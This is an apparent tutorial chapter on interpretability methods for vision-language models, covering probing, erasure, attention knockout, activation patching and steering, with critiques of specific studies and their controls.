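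That is enough to suggest an experiment. Suppose a researcher finds three heads that draw strongly on the banana tokens when the model answers "blue", and checks that those tokens aren't attention sinks. Attention knockout can test whether these heads supply the colour. If they do, blocking them from the banana tokens should lower the probability of "blue", while blocking them from equally many other image tokens should have little effect. If "blue" is just as likely after the banana tokens are blocked, either those heads weren't needed for the answer or the colour also reached it by another route.

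## Testing whether the model uses the information

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a VLM uses the banana's colour. They can erase the colour from the hidden states, stop some positions from attending to others, or copy in hidden states from a run on a different picture. Each can also damage the model in ways unrelated to colour, so researchers have to compare its effect with that of an equally large change that doesn't alter the colour information.

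### Erasing a property

If a linear probe can read the colour, an obvious next step is to remove whatever it reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, turned this idea into a test for text models. If the probe's weights are $w$, they subtract from each hidden state $h$ the part that lies along $w$:

$$h' = h - \frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $w = (1, 1)$, then $h' = (0.5, -0.5)$. Since $w^\top h'$ is always 0, the probe now gives every picture the same score. A new probe might still find the colour along another direction, so they train a second probe on the altered states, remove its direction too, and repeat until a linear probe is barely more accurate than always guessing the most common label. They then pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure how well it does its ordinary task.

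This can remove hundreds of directions, which would harm almost any model. The main control therefore removes equally many random directions. If that does as much damage, the experiment gives no evidence that the model used the property. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues attach the correct label to each erased state and retrain the output layer. If performance recovers, the missing label can account for the damage. (They call this control "selectivity", but it is not Hewitt and Liang's measure.)

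They erased six grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT and tested how often it still predicted the right word. Before they erased anything, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time, because the word was visible in the input. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
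|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 86.1 | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy does not predict how important a property is for the task. They report a rank correlation of "8.5" between the two, presumably meaning 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871.

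That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to be about 0.9 to be statistically significant. Raw accuracy is also a poor scale for comparing properties, since 93.5 per cent for named entities is only 7 points better than always guessing the most common label. If we use each probe's lead over that guess instead, the table's figures give a rank correlation of 0.77 with the loss in word accuracy.

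The phrase boundaries are better evidence for the same conclusion. Probes predicted them about 25 points better than guessing, yet erasing them did not hurt BERT's performance. The result depends on the task, though. When BERT had to fill in a hidden word, erasing the ends of phrases lowered its accuracy from 57.7 per cent by 1.5 points, about 1 point more than random removal did.

Elazar and colleagues also erased properties at earlier layers. In the hidden-word task, erasing the 12 parts of speech reduced performance most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes identified them accurately only towards the last layers. A researcher who chose a layer by probe accuracy would have missed the effect at layer 3.

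The weakness of the original experiment is that it removed so many directions. Erasing grammatical relations left only 30 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's hidden states. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that removing random directions did more harm than erasing either grammatical relations or the 45 parts of speech. They then tried mean projection, which removes one direction per class, the difference between the average state for that class and the average for the other classes. Erasing the 45 parts of speech this way lowered word accuracy from 94.1 to 65.4 per cent, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9. LEACE, which provably removes all linear information about a property, lowered it to 71.0 per cent. These results support the original conclusion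 that BERT uses parts of speech for this task, and they are much better evidence for it than the original experiment.

A positive result from erasure shows that the task depends on something that a linear probe could read at that layer and that correlates with the property. This may be a different property that happens to coincide with the labels. The test of Qwen3-VL in *Seen but Unsaid*, described earlier, used this kind of erasure at a single position. Erasing a banana's colour from a whole picture would require altering all forty of the banana's tokens, and probably others that had picked up the colour in the vision encoder.

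### Blocking attention

Attention knockout leaves the hidden states alone and cuts a connection between positions. The researcher adds a mask $M$ to the match scores before the model turns them into attention weights:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d} + M_{ij})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d} + M_{im})}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is $-\infty$ if position $i$ may not attend to position $j$, and 0 otherwise. The blocked weight becomes exactly zero and the remaining weights grow to fill the gap. In the earlier example, where the last position gave 79 per cent of its weight to a banana token and 11 per cent each to two others, blocking the banana token leaves the others with 50 per cent each.

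If the model gave its answer a probability of $p_1$ before the knockout and $p_2$ after it, the relative change is

$$100 \times \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1}$$

A fall in probability from 0.80 to 0.60 is a change of −25 per cent, and so is a fall from 0.04 to 0.03. In the first case the model still gives the same answer, so the percentage is best read alongside the original probability.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues introduced the method in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) to study how text-only models complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly. Because information blocked in one layer might already have passed in the layer before, they blocked nine neighbouring layers at once in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J.

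Stopping the last position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, with the largest effect in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking its attention to the other words ("is owned by") lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position apparently takes in the relation first and then retrieves the answer from the subject.

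Knockout shows where information moves but not what it is, so Geva and colleagues combined it with other methods. Using the logit lens, they found that the state at the subject's last token came to favour words related to the subject. In the later layers of GPT-2, these made up nearly half of its top 50 words. Cancelling the updates from early feed-forward networks cut this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention updates cut it by less than 30 per cent. The correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average at the subject's position. Yet in 68.2 per cent of the sentences given to GPT-2, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the answer as its top word. When they blocked attention to the subject, this figure fell to 30.2 per cent. The subject's state therefore held many associations, and the later attention layers extracted the relevant one.

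Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to VLMs. Their main results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers, and six types of question about photographs, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" They blocked attention in windows of nine layers. Stopping the last position from attending to the question in the middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to about 30 per cent. Stopping it from attending to the picture made almost no difference, except for a slight effect on questions about where an object was.

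The number of blocked connections can't explain this contrast. The picture had 576 tokens and the questions averaged about 11, so the harmless knockout blocked far more connections than the harmful one. When an experiment has no such contrast, the right control is to block attention to the same number of unrelated tokens.

Blocking the question from attending to the picture lowered the probability much more. It fell by about 60 per cent on average when the window covered the first few layers, and by about 21 per cent around layer 10 for four of the six question types. To find out what information moved at each stage, Zhang and colleagues separated the image tokens showing objects named in the question from the rest. The rest of the picture accounted for most of the first drop and the named objects for most of the second. The researchers infer that the question tokens first receive general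 information about the scene and then the details relevant to the question.

The second half of that inference is better supported than the first. In most pictures, the background covers many more tokens than the named objects, and losing that much input early in the model may be disruptive whatever the tokens show. Comparing the object tokens with an equal number of randomly chosen background tokens would have been fairer. The early drop was also much smaller in the 7B version of the model. To check whether unusual image tokens caused the pattern, Zhang and colleagues left out those with very large vectors, about 3 of the 576 per picture, and the results stayed the same.

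Zhang and colleagues gave the text-only model that LLaVA was built from detailed captions in place of the photographs. In the lower layers, information flowed directly from the caption to the last position, whereas in LLaVA they saw almost no direct flow from the picture to that position in those layers. Findings about information flow in a text model therefore do not reliably apply to a multimodal model built from it.

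They also deleted the image tokens from the last 20 layers of a related model, LLaVA-v1.6-13B. Its accuracy stayed the same and it ran about 40 per cent faster. This is good evidence that the model had already extracted the relevant information from the image by then, at least on questions like these. The study included only question types that the model handled well, and only questions it answered correctly, so it doesn't show where the model goes wrong.

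A large drop after a knockout is evidence that direct transfer between those positions in those layers contributes to the answer. It doesn't show that the transferred information was the colour, because blocking the banana tokens also withholds the banana's shape and position.

### Swapping hidden states

Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one the model computed for another input, the donor. Suppose the main input is the blue banana and the donor is the same picture with a yellow banana. The researcher runs both and saves the donor's hidden states, $\tilde{h}$. She then runs the blue banana again, overwrites the states at a chosen set of positions $S$ after layer $\ell$,

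$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow \tilde{h}_i^{\ell} \quad \text{for } i \in S,$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer moves towards "yellow", the difference between the two sets of states was enough to move it. Because the pictures differ only in the banana's colour, that difference must be the colour or something the model computed from it. With a lemon as the donor, it could be almost anything about the fruit.

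Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, measure the effect as the share of the possible change that the patch achieves:

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{main}}}{p_{\text{donor}} - p_{\text{main}}}$$

Each $p$ is the probability of the donor's answer, here "yellow", in the patched run, the main run without a patch, or the donor run. If that probability is 0.05 in the main run with the blue banana, 0.85 in the donor run with the yellow one, and 0.45 after patching, the score is 0.5. A suitable control is to patch from a second picture of a blue banana, which should leave the answer at "blue".

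Other studies corrupt the input and then restore part of the model's original computation. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds enough random noise to all the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restores one component at a time to the value it had without noise. It measures how much each restoration raises the correct answer's logit relative to an incorrect answer's. If the difference between the two logits is 4 without noise, −2 with noise and 1 after the restoration, the component has recovered 3 of the 6 points lost.

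Salazar and colleagues used patching to re-examine the route that Zhang and colleagues had found. They used pairs of pictures for which the same question had different answers. At every layer, they copied the states of all the text tokens except the one in the last position from the run on one picture into the run on the other, so that the text positions carried one answer and the image positions another. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B gave the answer from the text positions.

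| Task | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3.3% |
| Saying where one object is relative to another | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Saying where an object is in the picture | 0% | 89.9% |

When the model named objects, the answer passed directly from the image tokens to the last position, as Neo and colleagues' knockouts had suggested for LLaVA. For relations between objects, the answer passed from the image tokens to the text tokens in the intermediate layers, and from there to the last position. The route could also change with the prompt's wording, since text tokens began to carry object names as well when the prompt listed the possible answers.

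This may explain part of Zhang and colleagues' result, since three of their six question types named two options. Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026) likewise found, in their knockout study of video, *From Vision to Language*, that visual information entered the text mainly at the answer options. Knockout and patching can also give different results for the same route. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route, the models could use the text instead, so a knockout may show what a model can do rather than what it normally does.

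### A counting model where decoding and influence diverge

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probing and activation patching layer by layer in the same model, a 12-layer vision transformer with no language model attached. Many VLMs use a vision transformer as their vision encoder. This type of network has a token for each patch of the picture, plus a classification token that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture. All tokens can attend to one another in every layer, but the final classifier reads only the classification token.

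They trained the network to count black shapes on an empty background. Each picture contained 1 to 10 shapes, and each shape was either a square filling exactly one patch or a rectangle filling three. They kept a quarter of the 1,000 pictures for testing, and the network counted the shapes correctly in all 250 test pictures.

The patching experiments paired a picture of objects A and B with the same picture without B. The model answered "2" for the first and "1" for the second. The experiments then copied states from one run to the other at each layer in turn and measured the difference between the logits for "2" and "1".

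| Experiment | States copied | Donor | Effect on the answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Object B | Two objects | 1 becomes 2 | Early |
| 2 | Empty patches in B's place | One object | 2 becomes 1 | Early |
| 3 | Object A | Two objects | 1 becomes 2 | Middle |
| 4 | Object A | One object | 2 becomes 1 | Middle |
| 5 | Classification token | Two objects | 1 becomes 2 | Final |
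| 6 | Classification token | One object | 2 becomes 1 | Final |

In experiments 3 and 4, copying the state of object A from one picture to the other was enough to change the count, which is surprising because A is in the same place in both. By the middle layers, attention had brought in information from elsewhere, so A's state differed depending on whether B was present.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. For each picture, they used one object token, one background token and the classification token. All the probes did poorly in the early layers. In the middle layers, accuracy on the classification token rose above 90 per cent, while accuracy on object tokens climbed more slowly and passed 90 per cent only in the final layers.

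The two methods disagreed in both directions. Object tokens in the middle layers could change the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from these tokens very well, but they no longer affected the answer. The classification token already held a readable count in the middle layers, but swapping it there did not change the answer.

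Some of these results follow from the architecture and would occur in any network of this type that counts correctly. Copying all of B's patches before the first layer turns the one-object picture into the two-object picture, so the answer has to change. No probe could decode the count from a single black patch at that stage, because the patch looks the same whether the picture contains two objects or ten. The classifier uses only the classification token, so swapping that token after the last layer must transfer the donor's answer. Swapping any other token there must have no effect, however accurately a probe can decode the count from it.

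The results for the layers in between are specific to this network. Swapping the classification token in the middle layers would have changed the answer if the token had kept the count it held there. Instead, later layers apparently supplied the count again from the other tokens and overrode the swap. Object tokens also lost their influence earlier than the architecture required. In one example with four objects, swapping an object's state had no lasting effect from the tenth layer onwards, although the classification token could still have attended to it in later layers.

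The result for object tokens in the middle layers is real but less striking than it looks, because the probe had a harder task than the patch. The probe had to pick the exact count from ten possibilities, while the patch only had to change the answer from "1" to "2". A state that encoded only "there is another object" would be enough to change the answer, but not enough for the probe to identify the count. The probe was also trained on about 750 pictures, fewer than the 768 numbers in each state. A probe trained only to tell one object from two would be a fairer comparison.

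Tests with more objects support this reading. Huang and Chang removed both squares from a picture of a rectangle and two squares, and the network answered "1". Copying the rectangle's state from the full picture raised the answer to "2" in the eighth and ninth layers, but never to "3", the correct count for the full picture. With three squares removed, copying the states of the rectangle and one square briefly gave "3", but copying those of the rectangle and any two squares never gave "4". The object tokens seem to hold a partial or approximate count that can move the answer towards the full picture's count but doesn't determine it.

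The study is small, covering one trained copy of one image classifier, artificial black shapes aligned exactly with the image patches, and 20 pairs of pictures. Huang and Chang say the pattern was general across these pairs but don't report how many showed it. They also don't describe any swaps between different pictures with the same count, which would show how much a swap changes the answer when the count should stay the same. And since the network made no mistakes on its test pictures, the study can't show whether unused information explains wrong answers. The study is useful because it shows that probing and patching the same tokens can give opposite impressions, in either direction.

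### Choosing which positions to change

In text-only models, researchers can often patch a single position. The last token of a name such as "Beats Music" can attend to the whole name, and Geva and colleagues found that much of the model's information about the subject collected there. An image has no obvious equivalent to that token. If a banana covers forty tokens and a researcher patches only one, later layers can still read the original colour from the other thirty-nine.

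Patching the last position of the prompt, the other common choice, can also mislead. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine VLMs at intermediate layers, using a picture with the usual colour as the donor. Patching the last position switched 0 to 1 per cent of answers from the pictured colour to the usual one, while patching all the image tokens switched 51 to 84 per cent. The failure at the last position shows only that the colour hadn't yet reached that position or that later layers could retrieve it again, not that the model ignored it. After the final layer, patching the last position always transfers the donor's answer in any of these models.

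The best site to patch also depends on how the two runs differ. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) patches the last position of VLMs. Its two runs use the same picture, but the model is asked for what the picture shows in one and for what is usual in the other. Because this difference is in the text prompt, the researchers don't need to replace a colour spread over dozens of image tokens.

How to swap image tokens also depends on the model's architecture. *Dual-Pathway Circuits* points out that some VLMs place image tokens in the same sequence as the text, while Llama-3.2-Vision feeds the image in through separate cross-attention layers, so code that swaps image tokens in the sequence would find none there. Qwen3-VL has image tokens in the sequence, but as *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) explains, it also adds features from the vision encoder inside each of its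 first three layers. If a researcher swaps the image tokens only at the input to the first layer, those additions bring the original image back, so she has to keep swapping until the third layer has finished.

It therefore makes sense to swap all the image tokens first, one layer at a time, to find the layers at which the picture still affects the answer. The researcher can then swap only the banana's forty tokens and compare the result with swapping forty background tokens. If swapping the whole picture changes the answer but swapping the banana's tokens alone doesn't, information about the colour may have spread to tokens outside the banana, and she can widen the swap step by step until the answer changes.

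## How interventions can mislead

An intervention can change an answer exactly as predicted and still be poor evidence for the claim it was meant to test. One example is Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' study of blue bananas and other altered objects. They argue that VLMs detect unusual colours well and go wrong only during arbitration, the choice between the colour in the image and the object's usual colour. They support this with probes, the logit lens, patching and steering (adding a vector to the hidden states to push the model towards an answer).

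### The case for arbitration failure

The study tested ten VLMs, the largest with 72 billion parameters, on 493 pictures of objects in the wrong colour and 727 in which the objects' usual relative sizes were reversed. The size results are less reliable, because the models' answers to which object was bigger and which was smaller agreed only 48 to 54 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute this to keyword matching.

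For colour, the researchers trained linear probes on seven of the models. A tenth of the way through each network, the probes already had an AUROC above 0.86. Their average confidence differed by less than 0.03 between successes, where the model favoured the pictured colour, and failures, where it favoured the usual one. Encoding strength, the distance between a model's hidden states for the recoloured picture and for the original, was also similar for successes and failures.

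Across the seven models, encoding strength barely predicted the success rate (rank correlation 0.198), but the gap between the final logits for the two colours predicted it well (correlation 0.847). When the researchers replaced the states at every position in one layer with those from the original picture, 60 to 84 per cent of answers switched from the pictured colour to the usual one. Replacing the state at only the last position switched 0 to 1 per cent. Steering raised accuracy by at most 3.8 percentage points.

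### What the probes and correlations show

The correlation of 0.847 follows almost by definition. The study counts a picture as a success if the pictured colour has the higher logit after the final layer, that is, if the logit gap is positive. Models with larger average gaps will nearly always have positive gaps on more pictures.

The low correlation for encoding strength isn't informative either, because each model's hidden states have their own scale. The average distance was 178.60 in DeepSeek-Janus and 3.80 in LLaVA-Next, but their success rates were 91 and 82 per cent. The 47-fold difference in distance probably reflects the size of the numbers in the hidden states more than how well the models encode colour.

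Comparing successes with failures inside one model avoids this problem, but only if the failures are real. By the logit definition, InternVL2 failed on 212 of the 493 pictures, or 43 per cent. In the steering experiment, which used 293 of the same pictures, it failed on only 16.4 per cent before steering. A random choice of pictures can't plausibly explain that difference. The patching figures also imply that InternVL2 gave the pictured colour for about 80 of 100 pictures. If these figures reflect the answers it gave, at least three-fifths of its "failures" were correct answers. Qwen2-VL shows a similar discrepancy, failing on 28 per cent by one measure and 12 per cent by the other. It is then much less surprising that the colour was equally decodable in successes and failures.

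It is also unclear what the probes detected. They may have detected that a picture had been recoloured, perhaps from its texture, without identifying the colour. According to the paper's limitations section, probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test. A better test would train a probe to name the colour using one set of objects, then apply it to other objects whose colour the model gets wrong in its written answer.

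### Replacing every position at once

Suppose a researcher runs a model on an image of a blue banana and replaces layer 12's output at every position with the output from a run on a yellow banana. Every later layer then receives exactly what it received in the yellow-banana run, so the first token of the answer must be the same as in that run. Later tokens could differ, because they also pass through the lower layers, whose stored keys and values still come from the blue banana. Making the replacement after layer 2 or layer 30 would have the same effect on the first token, so the result can't show that layer 12 has a special role.

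The 60 to 84 per cent figure therefore mainly measures how often a model calls the blue banana blue and the yellow one yellow. This fits the study's finding that 79 to 94 per cent of answers switched when the unpatched model had given the pictured colour. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, which uses the same dataset, five VLMs named colours correctly 86 to 96 per cent of the time when the question and the picture didn't conflict.

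Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that none of the 900 patched runs switched from the usual colour to the pictured one, and conclude that the effect works in only one direction. But the donor was always an ordinary picture, so a switch to "blue" would have required a model to call a yellow banana blue.

The appendix on patching doesn't show how often the patched answer matched the donor's, which should be nearly always, or the result of patching at a different layer, which should be the same. Both would have helped readers interpret the patching. The appendix also lacks the detailed last-position results promised in the main text.

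Replacing only some positions is more informative because the outcome isn't determined in advance. If the image positions come from the yellow banana, the text positions still contain any information from the blue one, and later layers can use either. The table shows how many answers, out of 100 pictures, switched to the usual colour.

| Model | All positions | Image only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
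| LLaVA-v1.5 | 78 | 77 | 1 |
| InternVL2 | 63 | 51 | 1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 82 | 57 | 0 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 84 | 84 | 0 |

This is good evidence that the later layers of LLaVA-v1.5 still depend on the image positions for the colour. But Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also conclude that text positions provide no causal information about the answer, which the figures for Qwen2-VL contradict. Adding the text positions to the image patch raised the number of switches from 57 to 82. For about 25 pictures, the text positions must have held enough information to stop the answer from switching. Patching the text positions alone did nothing, presumably because later layers could still get the original colour from the image.

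### Reading the colour at the last position

The study uses the logit lens at the last position to find the layer where the pictured colour overtakes the usual one, and takes this crossover as a guide to where the model resolves the conflict. But patching the last position near that layer changed almost nothing, which suggests that the crossover marks where the lens can detect a preference rather than where the model resolves the conflict.

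The timing of the patch may be part of the reason. In the paper's illustrated examples, the patch was at layer 12 in LLaVA-v1.5 and layer 18 in Qwen2-VL, slightly before the preference usually appeared (the average crossovers were at 13.5 and 19.8). Later layers could also have retrieved the original colour.

The paper concludes more broadly that last-position patching doesn't work in VLMs. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that it does, if the layer is late enough. In one experiment, the two runs used the same question and differed only in the object's colour. Most of the shift towards the donor's answer built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting between 52 and 76 per cent of the way through the network. Researchers therefore need to test a range of layers before they can interpret a null result at one of them.

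### States the model never normally produces

Partial patching may create a combination of states that no real picture produces, such as image tokens from a yellow banana next to text tokens influenced by a blue one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a model's natural states for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc.

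They then examined three common kinds of intervention in language models: adding the average difference between two groups of states, rebuilding states from learned features, and swapping a learned subspace. All three produced states that differed from natural states more than natural states differed from each other.

An experiment that produces an unusual state can still be valid, because the unusual part can't affect the answer if later layers don't use it. But an unusual state may also activate a computation that never runs on real inputs, and that computation might happen to give the answer the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk by adding a penalty for unnatural states when they train the swap. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty made the altered states more natural without making the intervention less accurate. When an intervention involves no training,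 researchers can at least measure how far the altered states are from natural ones and check whether the effect still appears in the least unusual cases.

### Backup routes that hide real use

An ablation can also have too little effect because another part of the model compensates. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in a text-only model with 7 billion parameters in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They gave it prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which it should complete with "baseball". For each layer, they measured how much its output directly raised the answer's logit. They then replaced that output with the layer's output for other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

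For most layers and prompts, ablating a layer lowered the answer's logit by less than the layer's direct contribution. We would expect the fall to be at least as large as that contribution, since removing a layer may also disrupt later ones. In the examples shown, ablating an attention layer (layer 18 in one case) made layer 20 contribute more than usual. Some later feed-forward layers that normally lowered the answer's logit also lowered it less. If layer 18 adds 3 to the logit for "baseball", and removing it raises layer 20's contribution from 1 to 3, the logit falls by only 1, so the ablation understates layer 18's normal contribution by two-thirds.

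*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* gives an example in VLMs. The researchers showed models pictures of objects in unusual colours, asked what colour each object usually is, and looked for the attention heads that let the model answer from its general knowledge. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ablating 21 such heads together switched 68.4 per cent of these answers to the pictured colour. Ablating the most important head alone switched only 9.4 per cent, and in 85.5 per cent of the cases where ablating the group changed the answer, ablating any single head did not. In PaliGemma 3B, ablating one head switched 58.7 per cent. A researcher who ablated heads one at a time would have judged the mechanism important in PaliGemma and nearly absent in Qwen. These results don't show that other heads became more active, as in the Hydra effect, because many heads each making a small contribution would produce the same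 pattern.

The paper also claims that answering from the picture is the default, because ablating the same groups of heads changed only 0.8 to 7.5 per cent of answers about the pictured colour. But those heads were selected by comparing two questions about the same picture. When heads were selected by comparing two pictures with the same question, ablating them in the 3B version of Qwen switched 40.6 per cent of answers about the pictured colour and only 1.4 per cent of those about the usual colour. Some of the asymmetry therefore comes from how the heads were selected. In the other four models, ablating heads selected the second way switched between 1.8 and 32.1 per cent of answers about the pictured colour, which could mean either that these models depend less on those heads or that other components compensate more for their loss.

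To detect backup, researchers can ablate components in groups as well as singly, record logits as well as answers, and check whether later layers change their output. They can also hold the later layers at their original outputs to keep them from compensating.

### Erasing too much and too little

The main danger with erasure is that a probe's direction may not match the property it predicts. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 1 for a blue banana and −1 for a yellow one, and the second is 1 for a round plate and −1 for a square plate. If most blue bananas in the training pictures are on round plates, the probe may rely on both numbers equally, with weights (1, 1). Erasing that direction has the following effect:

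| Picture | State before | State after |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, round plate | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Yellow, square plate | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Blue, square plate | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Yellow, round plate | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) |

In the first two rows, erasure destroys the shape of the plate as well as the colour, so if the model then fails, we can't tell whether it needed the colour or the plate. In the last two, erasure leaves the colour untouched, so if the model succeeds, that doesn't show it can manage without the colour.

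Repeating the erasure until no linear probe works would remove the remaining colour information, but it would also remove information about the plate. Elazar and colleagues' original experiment on BERT had this problem on a larger scale. Methods such as LEACE remove less unrelated information, but they can leave nonlinear information that a later feed-forward network could still use. If blue is stored as 2 or −2 and yellow as 1 or −1, with both signs equally common, a linear probe finds nothing, although the absolute value identifies the colour.

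The first defence is to balance the training pictures so that the colour doesn't predict the plate. After erasing the colour, the researcher should train new probes, including nonlinear ones, to check that it is gone. Probes for the plate and other properties should still work.

### Patched directions that wake a dormant path

Researchers sometimes swap only the part of a hidden state that lies along one direction. They can use distributed alignment search to train that direction to change the answer as desired. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) warn that this method may find a direction that changes the answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

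They demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The output ignores the first number, and the second is always 0, so the output normally comes entirely from the third. Suppose the input is 1, with hidden state (1, 0, 1), and we patch it from an input of 5 along the direction that raises the first two numbers equally. The first numbers of the two hidden states differ by 4, and the patch adds half of that to each of the first two numbers, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had transferred the input. But the patch produced this output by reading the first number, which the output ignores, and changing the second, which is normally inactive.

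Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then begins to say that John gave something to someone, the model correctly continues with "Mary". Earlier work traced how the model tracks the order of the names, and found no significant role for one feed-forward layer along the way. Makelov and colleagues trained two directions to make the model behave as if the names were in the other order, one in that layer and one in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much patching along each direction reduced the correct name's lead over the other name, with 100 per cent meaning that the lead disappears.

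| What they patched | Reduction in lead | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

In the feed-forward layer, intervening on one direction had a large effect, but swapping the entire layer slightly strengthened the right answer. That would be strange if the layer normally supplied the information. In the residual stream, intervening on the direction and on the whole state had similar effects.

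Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, regard a switch rate of 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. Their own experiments often reach much higher rates, such as about 85 per cent on a reasoning task in another model. Makelov and colleagues prefer to measure the change in the lead because several components often share a task, and a component that halves the lead matters even if the answer stays the same. This argument is reasonable, and a low switch rate doesn't explain why the direction had more effect than the layer containing it.

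Wu and colleagues also argue that the test in the table's third row would reject good directions, but their example uses a vector of the wrong length. They apply the test to the third number in the tiny network. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves the direction (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. The vector's length is about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define their patch for vectors of length 1. With the vector rescaled to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the direction passes the test, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection.

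This doesn't fix the test in the tiny network, because the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory also passes. The network's single output depends on only one direction in the hidden state, and patching along that direction always transfers the donor's output.

The deeper disagreement is about whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu and colleagues see these effects as facts about distributed representations, which need not correspond to individual numbers in the hidden state. Makelov and colleagues accept that their labels are artificial in the tiny network, because rotating its hidden state would make the illusory direction the faithful one. But they reply that a similar change in GPT-2 would have to combine separate components of the model.

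The most useful way to check whether a particular layer supplies a banana's colour is to swap the entire layer. If the swap has no effect, a direction in that layer that changes "blue" to "yellow" is poor evidence that the layer supplies the colour.

### Steering and the strength of a push

Steering has the same weakness. Hase and others (2023) found that editing a fact in a language model can succeed even in weights where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues, who cite this result, attribute it to the edit creating a new path to the answer. Successfully changing a model's output is therefore weak evidence about how the model normally arrives at its answer.

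To steer the models, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues subtracted the average state for the original pictures from the average for recoloured ones, then added a multiple of the difference at every position. They got their best result from a second version, based on learned features. Applied at InternVL2's third layer, it corrected 14 of 293 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. Neither version gained more than 0.3 points near the crossover. They tested five layers and several strengths for each model and reported the best layer, so some of the gain may be due to chance.

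The vector represents the difference that recolouring makes, so adding it in an early layer strengthens the visual evidence itself. That should also help a model whose problem was weak evidence, so even a real gain wouldn't favour arbitration over perception. Useful controls would include random vectors of the same length and ordinary pictures, to check that a steered model still calls a yellow banana yellow. The layer and strength should be chosen on pictures not used in the test.

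Varying an intervention's strength can also help distinguish a specific effect from general damage. In *FLIP*, an ICML workshop paper, Juanico and Atienza (2026) varied it at the last step before the output layer. They raised every number in the normalised final state that fell below a chosen threshold, so a higher threshold changed more numbers by larger amounts. They tested Qwen3-VL-4B on 7,056 pairs, each consisting of a photograph and a type of object to find, and measured recall, the share of the objects that the model located correctly.

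| Threshold | Change in recall |
|---|---|
| −50 | +0.002 |
| −5 | +0.027 |
| −1 | +0.048 |
| 0 | +0.059 |
| 0.5 | +0.026 |
| 1 | −0.531 |

Sweeping the threshold shows a range of modest gains followed by a collapse. Testing only at 0 would suggest a useful improvement, and testing only at 1 would suggest that the intervention simply breaks the model, although general damage wouldn't normally produce the gains seen elsewhere in the sweep.

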